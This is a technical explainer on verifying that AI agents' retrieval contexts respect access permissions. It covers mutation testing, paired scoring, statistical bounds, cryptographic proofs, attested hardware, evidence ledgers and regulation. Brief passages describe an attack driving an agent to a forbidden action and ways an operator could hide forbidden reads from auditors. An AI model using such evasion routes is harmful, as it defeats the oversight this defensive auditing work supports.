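An operator can check whether the tests catch faults by deliberately breaking a copy of the program, a method called mutation testing. If the tests still pass, they can't detect that fault. Liu's tests detected 71 deliberate faults. The table applies five of Liu's kinds of fault to the earlier example, in which Alice told the agent privately that she was looking for another job.

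| Fault put into the check | What happens | Test that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the comparison of viewers and audiences | The note enters a group chat that includes Bob | A planted fact |
| Skip the check on direct lookups | The agent can fetch the note by its identifier | A planted fact, requested by its identifier |
| Combine the audiences of merged notes instead of intersecting them | Bob receives a summary that mentions the job search | A planted fact in a summary |
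| Check permissions after ranking | The note stays out but takes a place from a permitted one | Removal of forbidden items |
| Reject a valid grant | A note that the owner released to Bob stays hidden | Confirmation that permitted items arrive |

The last two faults expose nothing, so tests that look only for forbidden items would miss both. The number of detected faults shows that the tests can detect 71 particular mistakes, but it doesn't show that the system is free of errors, since a real error could be one that nobody thought to imitate. Liu's tests also predate the version of the code used in the main experiment. An operator who reports such a result should also report how many deliberate faults the tests missed.

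### Checking that permitted items arrive

A system that returns nothing passes every test for forbidden items. Liu's paper contains an unintended example. In one study of speed, the system denied all 120 searches and returned nothing, so a count of exposures in those searches would have been zero.

*Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* reports on two memory systems that returned no forbidden item in 202 cases. One included the expected permitted item in 26.2 per cent of cases and the other in 70.3 per cent, a difference that the violation counts alone don't show. The systems used different search methods, so the gap can't all come from how they handled permissions.

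Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, make the arrival of permitted information part of the score. Each of their tests pairs a forbidden use of information with a permitted use that the task requires. Let *x* be 1 if the forbidden use happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let *y* be 1 if the required use happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score for the pair is

(1 − *x*)*y*,

which is 1 only if the system blocks the forbidden use and completes the required one. The researchers score each pair before taking the average. Suppose a system lets both uses through in half the pairs and blocks both in the rest. Separate averages would credit it with blocking half the forbidden uses and completing half the required ones. Its paired score is zero, because it never told the two apart.

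One tested design based its decisions only on the class of information. It withheld most of the forbidden values but scored zero, because the permitted value in each pair belonged to the same class as the forbidden one. When the system tied each permission to a particular item and an ordinary program enforced the decision, the score rose to about 99 per cent.

In another comparison, a language model and an ordinary program each assembled records from the same fragments. Neither carried out a forbidden use in 80 runs, but the model completed only 14 of the 40 permitted uses, while the program completed all 40. The researchers also found that passing information through an extra agent reduced both unsafe proposals and successful permitted uses. A fall in violations may therefore mean only that the system has become less able to complete its tasks.

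These tests check actions, such as sending a record to someone. To test what enters the agent's context, a tester could pair passage A, which Bob may not read, with passage D, which he may, and write one question that matches both. The test passes only if the context includes D and not A.

### What a count of zero shows

Suppose every test has the same probability *p* of finding an exposure, independently of the others. The probability of finding none in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

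(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the true rate were above the bound, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row would be less than 5 per cent. After 300 clean tests, the bound is 1 per cent. The shortcut slightly overstates the bound when *n* is small. With zero violations in 15 tests, it gives 20 per cent, while the exact bound is 18.1 per cent.

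The bound is the highest rate that fits the result reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower, or zero. But no finite number of tests without a violation can bring the bound to zero. At 10,000 calls a day, even a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 30 exposures a day.

*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) reports that leakage between customers fell from two queries in 1,000 (0.2 per cent) to zero in 1,000 when the permission filter was moved into the database. These counts alone don't establish an improvement. Zero leaks in 1,000 queries puts an upper bound of 3/1,000, or 0.3 per cent, on the new design's leak rate, which is higher than the 0.2 per cent measured for the old design. If the new design also leaked on 0.2 per cent of queries, it would still have about a 14 per cent chance of showing no leaks in the test. If both designs leaked equally often and there were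 two leaks in total, both would come from the old design about one time in four.

Budigi and Sirigiri also argue from the design, which is a better reason to expect fewer leaks. They produced their leaks by simulating bugs in application code, and they say that filtering inside the database makes such leaks impossible. But the query they print lists the customer and the permitted users as ordinary search conditions, which the application must include each time and a programmer could leave out. PostgreSQL's row-level security, which attaches the rule to the table, would better support their argument. The 0.2 per cent also depends on which bugs they simulated, so it doesn't estimate how often companies' systems leak.

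Liu's guarded memories produced 200,000 contexts without a forbidden item. The contexts came from 10,000 histories, with ten for each history in each of the two memories. Contexts from one history involve the same people and facts, so a fault that affects one may well affect the others. Liu generated the histories independently, so the bound should be based on the number of histories. This gives an upper bound of 3/10,000, or 0.03 per cent, on the share of such histories that would contain an exposure. Dividing 3 by 200,000 would give 0.0015 per cent, but would wrongly treat every context as separate evidence.

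Zero violations are weaker evidence when researchers repeat a small number of scenarios, because the repeated runs may not be independent. In Zhang and colleagues' paired tests, the final design disclosed no forbidden value word for word in 2,304 trials. One group of 576 runs came from 32 scenarios, each repeated 18 times. If all 576 runs were independent, the 95 per cent upper bound on that group's disclosure rate would be about 0.5 per cent. If repeating a scenario always gave the same result, there would be only 32 separate tests, and the bound would be about 9 per cent. The right bound is probably somewhere between the two.

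Some statistical methods understate this uncertainty. Liu and colleagues give a rate of 0.0 per cent for the filter that stopped long verbatim copying, with an interval from 0.0 to 0.0, but a finite test cannot establish that the true rate is exactly zero. Methods that estimate uncertainty by resampling the observed results produce such intervals when there are no failures, because every new sample is also free of failures.

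### What the bound does not cover

The 3/*n* bound applies to requests like those in the test. If a tester draws 1,000 requests at random from last month's traffic, the bound applies to that mix of users, subjects and routes as a whole. The violation rate for a rare kind of request could be much higher. Suppose one request in a thousand concerns personnel files and the filter fails on all of them. The sample still has a more than one-in-three chance of containing no such request, in which case the test would miss the failure.

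A bound also doesn't apply to folders the test never reaches. A tester who used only inbox emails could have run a million tests without finding a violation while Copilot was summarising labelled emails in Sent Items and Drafts. Budigi and Sirigiri's result covers only their simulated queries, and Liu's covers only histories from one generator. Results could differ for a company's old files, misidentified users or unusual tools.

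A tester can get a bound for each important part of the system by testing each one separately. If 300 independent tests of one route find no violations, the bound for that route is 1 per cent. Covering ten routes this way takes 3,000 tests. Running all 3,000 on a single route, again with no violations, would lower its bound to 0.1 per cent but leave the other nine untested.

She should also try requests that seem especially likely to fail, such as a question from someone who changed teams an hour ago. These are often the best way to find faults. But because she chose them on purpose, finding no violations among them doesn't give an upper bound on the violation rate in ordinary traffic. She should report the two sets of tests separately and repeat both after a change to the software, the index or the permissions.

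A zero also covers only the event that the testers counted. In one experiment in *Deny Without Disabling*, an attack made an agent carry out a particular forbidden action in 21 of 24 scenarios. Adding controls reduced that number to zero, but four of the 24 scenarios still ended in a state that broke the test's security rules.

### How researchers have tested protection

Liu and colleagues' survey shows how often research on retrieval systems falls short of these standards. They searched three collections of papers up to 17 July 2026 and found 8,978 unique records. After screening, they obtained the full text of 824 papers, each read by two trained annotators. They kept the 118 studies that tested a protection on a retrieval system and measured the result. The 32 annotators agreed closely on what each study had measured, with a kappa of 0.867 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement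 expected by chance).

| Main thing measured | Studies |
|---|---|
| Resistance to manipulated documents or instructions, and correct attribution of answers | 47 |
| Blocking of access to restricted documents or answers | 26 |
| Detection of whether a system had used a document collection | 18 |
| Protected text or personal details in answers | 14 |
| Reconstruction of documents from stored data | 7 |
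| Mathematical privacy bounds or similar indirect measures | 6 |

Only the 26 studies of blocked access come close to testing the operator's claim. Some of these measure whether the system refuses to answer, which doesn't show what was in the context.

Most of the tests were weak. In 51 of the 118 studies, the attacker could send only one query, and another 25 involved no interactive querying at all. Only 11 let the attacker send several queries and adapt them to the replies. The most common test collections contained general questions answered from encyclopedias and web pages, which contain little confidential information. Only 16 studies modelled an authorised user, such as an employee with an ordinary account who asks about something they aren't allowed to see.

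The survey rates the treatment of uncertainty as a high concern in 72 studies (61 per cent), because they report single figures without intervals, repeated runs or statistical tests. Even so, 108 studies (92 per cent) claim that their method improves protection. Nine report mixed results, and one reports that protection got worse. Researchers nearly always tested their own defences, often against attacks they had implemented themselves, and journals and conferences may be less likely to publish failures. The 92 per cent therefore measures how often researchers report success, and an operator can't use it to estimate how likely a given protection is to work.

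## Can an outsider check the claim without trusting the operator?

An operator that audits its own agent wants a good result, just as a researcher who tests his own defence does. Suppose Carla complains to the data protection authority that her personnel file reached Bob's agent. The company denies it and sends the authority its context record for the call, which lists only items that Bob was allowed to read.

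The authority can look up the items on that list, but it can't see the index, so it doesn't know what the search should have returned. It has to trust the company's labels, and it can't tell whether the company left an item out or wrote the whole record after the fact. A customer who rents an agent as a service has the same problem. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *zkRAG* that clients of a search service can't tell a faithful search from a manipulated one, because the provider keeps the embeddings and the index private.

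The operator could give the outsider full access, and a regulator may have the power to insist on it. But a customer who inspected a shared index would see other customers' documents, and full access today doesn't show what the index held at an earlier date. Cryptography can bind the operator to the data it held at the time without revealing that data, and let it prove things about the data later.

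### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment is a short value that fixes a larger, secret one. The operator picks a random number *r*, computes the hash *H*(*r*, *x*) of the secret *x* and publishes the result. Because *r* is unknown, nobody can work out *x* from the hash, even if *x* is something easy to guess, such as a salary. When the operator later reveals *r* and *x*, anyone can recompute the hash and check whether *x* has changed.

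To commit to a whole index, the operator hashes each passage, hashes those hashes in pairs, and keeps pairing and hashing the results until only one hash, the Merkle root, remains. Changing any passage changes the root. To show that passage C belongs to an index of a million passages, the operator needs to reveal only C and about 20 hashes.

The operator can make changes to a log detectable in a similar way, by sending the newest hash in the log's hash chain to the authority every night. If it later alters an entry covered by one of those hashes, the log will no longer match that hash.

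A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a computation on committed data was correct without seeing the data. The prover turns the computation into equations and proves that it has secret values that satisfy all of them. Checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the computation.

Sorting is a good example, because every search by relevance has to rank its results. The prover supplies a list that it claims is the sorted version of another. To check that both contain the same numbers, the proof uses a random number *α* and tests whether

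(*α* − *x*₁)(*α* − *x*₂)…(*α* − *x*ₙ) = (*α* − *y*₁)(*α* − *y*₂)…(*α* − *y*ₙ).

If the original list is 5, 2, 9 and the sorted one is 2, 5, 9, then both products are 108 when *α* = 11. If a cheating prover replaces the 9 in the sorted list with an 8, the second product is 162. Two different lists of three numbers can agree for at most two values of *α*, and real systems draw *α* at random from a range so large that picking one of those values is practically impossible. The proof then only has to show that the first *k* entries are in order and that no later entry ranks ahead of them.

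### V3DB, from snapshot to proof

*V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies these tools to a vector database whose operator may cheat by cutting the search short to save money, answering from an old copy, or favouring a sponsor's documents. The system has three stages.

First, the operator prepares a snapshot of the database. It groups similar vectors into lists, each with a central vector, and compresses the vectors into short codes. Equations can't describe a loop of unknown length, so every list must have the same number of slots. The program moves some vectors out of overfull lists and fills empty slots with dummies. A flag *f* is 1 for real vectors and 0 for dummies. The operator then publishes a commitment to the snapshot, and a new one whenever the database changes.

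Second, the client sends a request vector and receives the best *k* items, as in an ordinary search. The proof comes later, so it doesn't delay the answer.

Third, if the client challenges the result, the operator produces a proof that the published procedure, run on the committed snapshot, gives exactly that list. The proof covers five steps:

1. Compute the distance from the request to the centre of every list.
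2. Select the closest lists.
3. Build tables of distances for the compressed codes.
4. Score every place in the selected lists.
5. Return the best *k* items.

With one million image vectors of 128 numbers each, generating a proof took 6.4 seconds in a fast setting and 29.2 seconds in a more accurate one, on a server with 256 processor cores. With vectors of 960 numbers, it took 13.4 and 264 seconds respectively. In separate tests on smaller indexes, checking a proof took about a hundredth of a second or less.

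Even in the slower setting, the search ranked the true nearest neighbour among the 128-number vectors first for only 50 per cent of requests. The same kind of index without proofs scored the same, so adding proofs did not lower the accuracy. The search often ranks the wrong vector first because it examines only a few lists and uses compressed codes.

Producing proofs only on demand saves work, but the operator must still keep every old snapshot it might need for a proof, including passages that people have since deleted. V3DB also doesn't prevent the operator from refusing to produce a proof, so a customer's contract should treat a missing proof as a failed one.

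### Atlas and VeriRAG

Many real systems use HNSW, an index in which a search moves from vector to linked vector. This search is hard to express in equations because each step depends on the last. In *Atlas*, Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues (2026) solve this by rearranging the search into a fixed number of identical steps. They prove that the rearranged search returns the same result as the original if it has enough steps. If it runs out of steps, it returns the best result it has found, which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on the collections of whole-number vectors.

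Atlas also processes the whole index once in advance. Each proof then covers only the vectors and links that the search touched, so proving a search takes only two and a half times as long when the database is a hundred times larger.

Lin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *VeriRAG*, use an index of lists, like V3DB, and report results for a collection of 37 gigabytes.

| System | Collection | Time to prove one search | Time to check the proof |
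|---|---|---|---|
| V3DB | 1 million vectors | 6.4 to 29.2 seconds | Milliseconds |
| Atlas | 1 million vectors | 0.80 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| Atlas | 100 million vectors | 1.98 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| VeriRAG | 37 gigabytes | 96 seconds | 3 seconds |

These times come from different machines and levels of accuracy. In the Atlas rows, the true nearest neighbour came first for more than 90 per cent of requests. Avramov and colleagues also ran their own comparison of the systems, using similar hardware where they could. VeriRAG's proving time rose with the size of the collection, from 6.6 seconds on one set of encyclopedia questions to 96.2 seconds on the largest collection. On the first set, Atlas needed 2.5 seconds and led to better answers. Avramov and colleagues built Atlas, the system their comparison favours, but the gap is large.

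Atlas is slower with long vectors. With 960 numbers per vector, a proof took 37 seconds to make and almost two seconds to check. Text embeddings are often that long. In one test, shortening them cut the time but made the answers somewhat worse.

For a company whose agents make 10,000 searches a day, proving every search would take about five and a half hours of machine time at 2 seconds each, and 267 hours at 96 seconds. The shorter time is practical, but at 96 seconds per search most operators would prove only a sample. The outsider would have to choose that sample after the operator had committed to its answers. Otherwise the operator could behave well only in the searches it expected to prove.

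### A valid proof of an exposure

None of V3DB's five steps checks permissions. If Bob asks about the office closure and the search returns A, B and C, the company can produce a valid proof that these were the three best passages in the committed snapshot, even though the policy forbids Bob to see two of them.

The permission filter therefore has to be part of the proven computation. V3DB already has a device that could be adapted for this. It scores each place as

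*D* = *f* · *d* + (1 − *f*) · *d*ₘₐₓ,

where *d* is the distance to the request and *d*ₘₐₓ is larger than any real distance. A dummy has *f* = 0 and so ends up at the bottom of the ranking. If *g* is 1 when the viewer may read the item and 0 when he may not, replacing *f* with *f* · *g* would push forbidden passages to the bottom as well. The proof would have to compute *g* from the committed label and Bob's groups, because otherwise the operator could set it to anything. The search would also have to drop any result at distance *d*ₘₐₓ, or forbidden passages could still fill the last places when few permitted ones were available. Qiu and colleagues did not build or test this, so its cost is unknown.

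Even then, the labels may already be wrong when the operator commits to them. In the call that the auditor examined, passage E had an outdated label, and a proof would show that the filter correctly admitted it under that label. To detect the outdated label, an outsider needs evidence from the system where the owner set the permission, such as a signed and dated list of who may read the passage.

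The operator must also use the right snapshot. V3DB relies on the application to establish which commitment is current, for instance through a public log. Without such a check, the company could answer Bob's question from last month's snapshot, when he still had access to more documents, and the proof would still be valid. The query vector can also be wrong, because V3DB proves the search for a given vector but not that the vector came from Bob's words.

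Atlas also has a gap in completeness. It proves that the search followed the links in the committed index, but not that the links are sensible. An operator could build an index in which no link leads to passage D, so Bob would never receive D even though every proof would pass. Avramov and colleagues note that other techniques can prove an index is well formed, but Atlas doesn't include them.

### From the search result to the model

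A proven search result is only one part of the model's context. The company could prove that the search returned C, D and F, then add entry M from shared memory before calling the model. M contains the board's plan, and a proof about the document index doesn't cover shared memory.

One remedy is to prove the model's computation as well. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) creates a single proof for an agent's whole run. The proof covers the steps from the input text to the model's output, and ties each tool result to evidence that it came from the named website or program. If the outsider has a commitment to the complete input, the operator can't feed the model something else and still prove the same output.

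This is impressive but slow. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, proving a run of 512 tokens took about 0.4 seconds per token, or almost three and a half minutes. Proving a run of a coding assistant took 100 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.28 seconds. Company agents often use much larger models and read tens of thousands of tokens. The proof also doesn't show whether Bob was allowed to see a tool result, only where the result came from. An operator would have to add the permission rule to the proof, as with V3DB.

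### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner can't read or change. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how an outsider can use remote attestation to check what runs there. When the program starts, the processor hashes its code and configuration. The outsider sends a fresh random number, and the processor signs a report containing that number and the hash, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The random number keeps the operator from reusing an old report.

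The company could put the search, the permission filter and the program that writes Bob's prompt in one protected area. The program would create a signing key there and include the public half in the attestation report. For each call, it would sign a statement containing the index commitment, the viewers, the items returned and the hash of the exact text it sent to the model. An auditor who had read the code and found its hash in the report would know that the program sends the model that text and nothing else.

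The model can run on protected hardware too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the processor and the graphics chips each produce an attestation, and the hardware encrypts the links between them. The chips release their session keys only after the attestation checks succeed. Prompts and the KV cache stay protected throughout. If another company runs the model without such hardware, the auditor can establish what the program sent but not what that company added.

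Protected hardware needs far less extra computing than proofs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) ran complete retrieval systems, including the document database, in protected areas and measured an overhead of 7 per cent. An operator could therefore cover every call. But as Qiu and colleagues point out, the operator would have to run the protection all the time, even for calls nobody questions.

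The outsider also has to trust that the manufacturer's design is sound and that its signing keys are safe, since someone with a stolen key could sign a false report. Qiu and colleagues identify another risk in side channels, clues such as timing that may reveal protected data. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) reduces the amount of trusted hardware by letting an ordinary graphics chip do the heavy calculations and checking its results inside the protected area. The outsider must still trust that area and the code in it.

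Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is correct. If a programmer reversed a comparison in the filter, the attestation report would still confirm that the faulty filter was running. The hash covers only the program as it started, so labels and documents that arrive later need their own commitments. An outsider must also still trust the rest of the trusted base, including the login service that identifies Bob to the program.

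The report also does not rule out a second, unprotected copy of the agent at the company. Bob's software could guard against this by rejecting any answer without a valid signed statement.

### Evidence ledgers

Ledgers need fewer resources and are easier to add to existing agents. *Poster*, a short conference paper by Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), describes a ledger called ProofWeave. It joins three things that companies usually log separately: what the agent tried to do, what the control decided, and the policy in force at that moment. For Bob's search, one signed entry would hold the request, the filter's decision to admit C, D and F, and the version of the access rules. A hash chain and sequence numbers reveal later changes. By default, the ledger stores hashes or protected references instead of prompts and documents. If evidence is missing, a check returns "indeterminate" instead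 of "pass".

The paper estimates that ProofWeave reduces the possible matches between actions and decisions from 10,201 to one. The larger number is 101 action records multiplied by 101 decision records, which is the worst case for logs that nobody has indexed. Recording the same identifier for each call in both logs would remove most of those matches without a new ledger. The paper's case study covers an agent that checks program code rather than one that searches documents.

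In *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), each receipt ties one statement in the answer to the exact words in the source, the version of the source, its access state, and the sequence of steps that produced the answer. Suppose the agent reads a forbidden paper and then tells Bob that the Leeds lease ends in June. Someone could hide the forbidden read by attaching another call's genuine citation of passage C. The citation and the log would each look correct.

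The researchers tried 1,280 swaps of this kind between statements, runs and sources, and the receipts revealed 1,275. For swaps that moved evidence from one statement to another, a citation with a separate log detected only 18 per cent. A shared run number raised this to 23 per cent, and the full receipt raised it to 99 per cent. Making and checking a receipt took less than a thousandth of a second.

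An outsider who relies on a receipt must still trust the program that records the run, which computes the hash only after the agent has answered. If that program leaves out passage A before computing the hash, the receipt will be valid for a history without A.

The same problem affects every tamper-evident log. An event that nobody recorded has no entry or sequence number, so checking the log won't reveal that it is missing. Lupo and colleagues acknowledge that their ledger doesn't prove that every event was reported or that every statement in it is true.

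An auditor can find missing entries by comparing the log with records held by someone other than the company. If the model's provider billed the company for 10,000 calls on a day when the log shows 9,940, 60 calls are missing from the log. If users' software receives a signed receipt with each answer, the auditor can also ask a user such as Bob for a few of his receipts and look for them in the log. Both methods find missing calls, but finding an item missing from a recorded call requires a data store's own log or attested code. The company might also show the authority one log and its customers another. Publishing the log's newest hash where everyone can see it makes this difficult.

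### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks, monitor the system after its release, and supervise its operation. Articles 19 and 26 generally require providers and the organisations that use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

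These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect in July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Many office agents will never fall under Article 12. An agent that compares candidates for a promotion probably would, because Annex III includes systems meant for decisions on promotion or dismissal, but one that finds documents about a lease would not.

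Article 12 also doesn't require logs to contain the model's context. It sets minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Those logs must include the period of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An operator of another high-risk system could record many events and still be unable to show which passages its model received.

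### Accountability under the GDPR

If the agent handles personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, whatever the system's risk class. Under Article 5, the organisation that decides how and why to use the data is responsible for following the regulation's principles and must "be able to demonstrate compliance". The principles include using data only for compatible purposes, using no more than necessary, and protecting it from unauthorised access.

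This puts the burden on Carla's employer. If the authority asks whether her file reached Bob's agent, "we have no evidence that it did" is a weak reply. But the GDPR doesn't require any particular kind of proof. The record of processing required under Article 30 covers purposes, categories of data and categories of recipients, but not each time a program read a file, so a company could keep a perfect record without knowing what was in the context of Bob's agent.

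Under Article 58 of the GDPR, the authority can demand information and access to the company's data and equipment. It can therefore get the index and the labels, but it can't recover a context that nobody recorded. The GDPR covers only personal data, so it doesn't protect a board paper that contains none.

### SOC 2 and ISO 42001

Customers often ask a software company for a SOC 2 report. An independent accountant writes it, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. For a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the company's controls are suitably designed at one date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often by sampling. The report always covers security, but covering confidentiality and privacy is optional.

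The accountant tests the controls that the company describes. Suppose one control is that the index copies the reader lists every midnight. The accountant picks 25 nights, finds that the copy ran on all of them, and reports no exceptions. If Carla left the department at noon, she could still have received personnel files until midnight, even though the control worked as described. A SOC 2 report therefore doesn't normally show whether any particular context was sound. A customer should check whether the system description includes the agent at all, and whether it omits the company that runs the model, as the rules allow.

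ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A certification body checks that the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and impacts, and followed its own procedures. Under a control in the standard's annex, the organisation decides when to keep event logs, and should keep them at least while the system is in use. An organisation can leave out an annex control if it justifies the decision. As with SOC 2, the certificate gives no result for individual model calls.

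Both kinds of audit could provide better evidence if the operator made context checks one of its controls. For example, it could promise to have a separate program recompute the admissible set for 1,000 randomly chosen calls every month, using permissions from the original document systems. The accountant could then test whether the operator drew the sample properly, ran the check and followed up every exposure it found.
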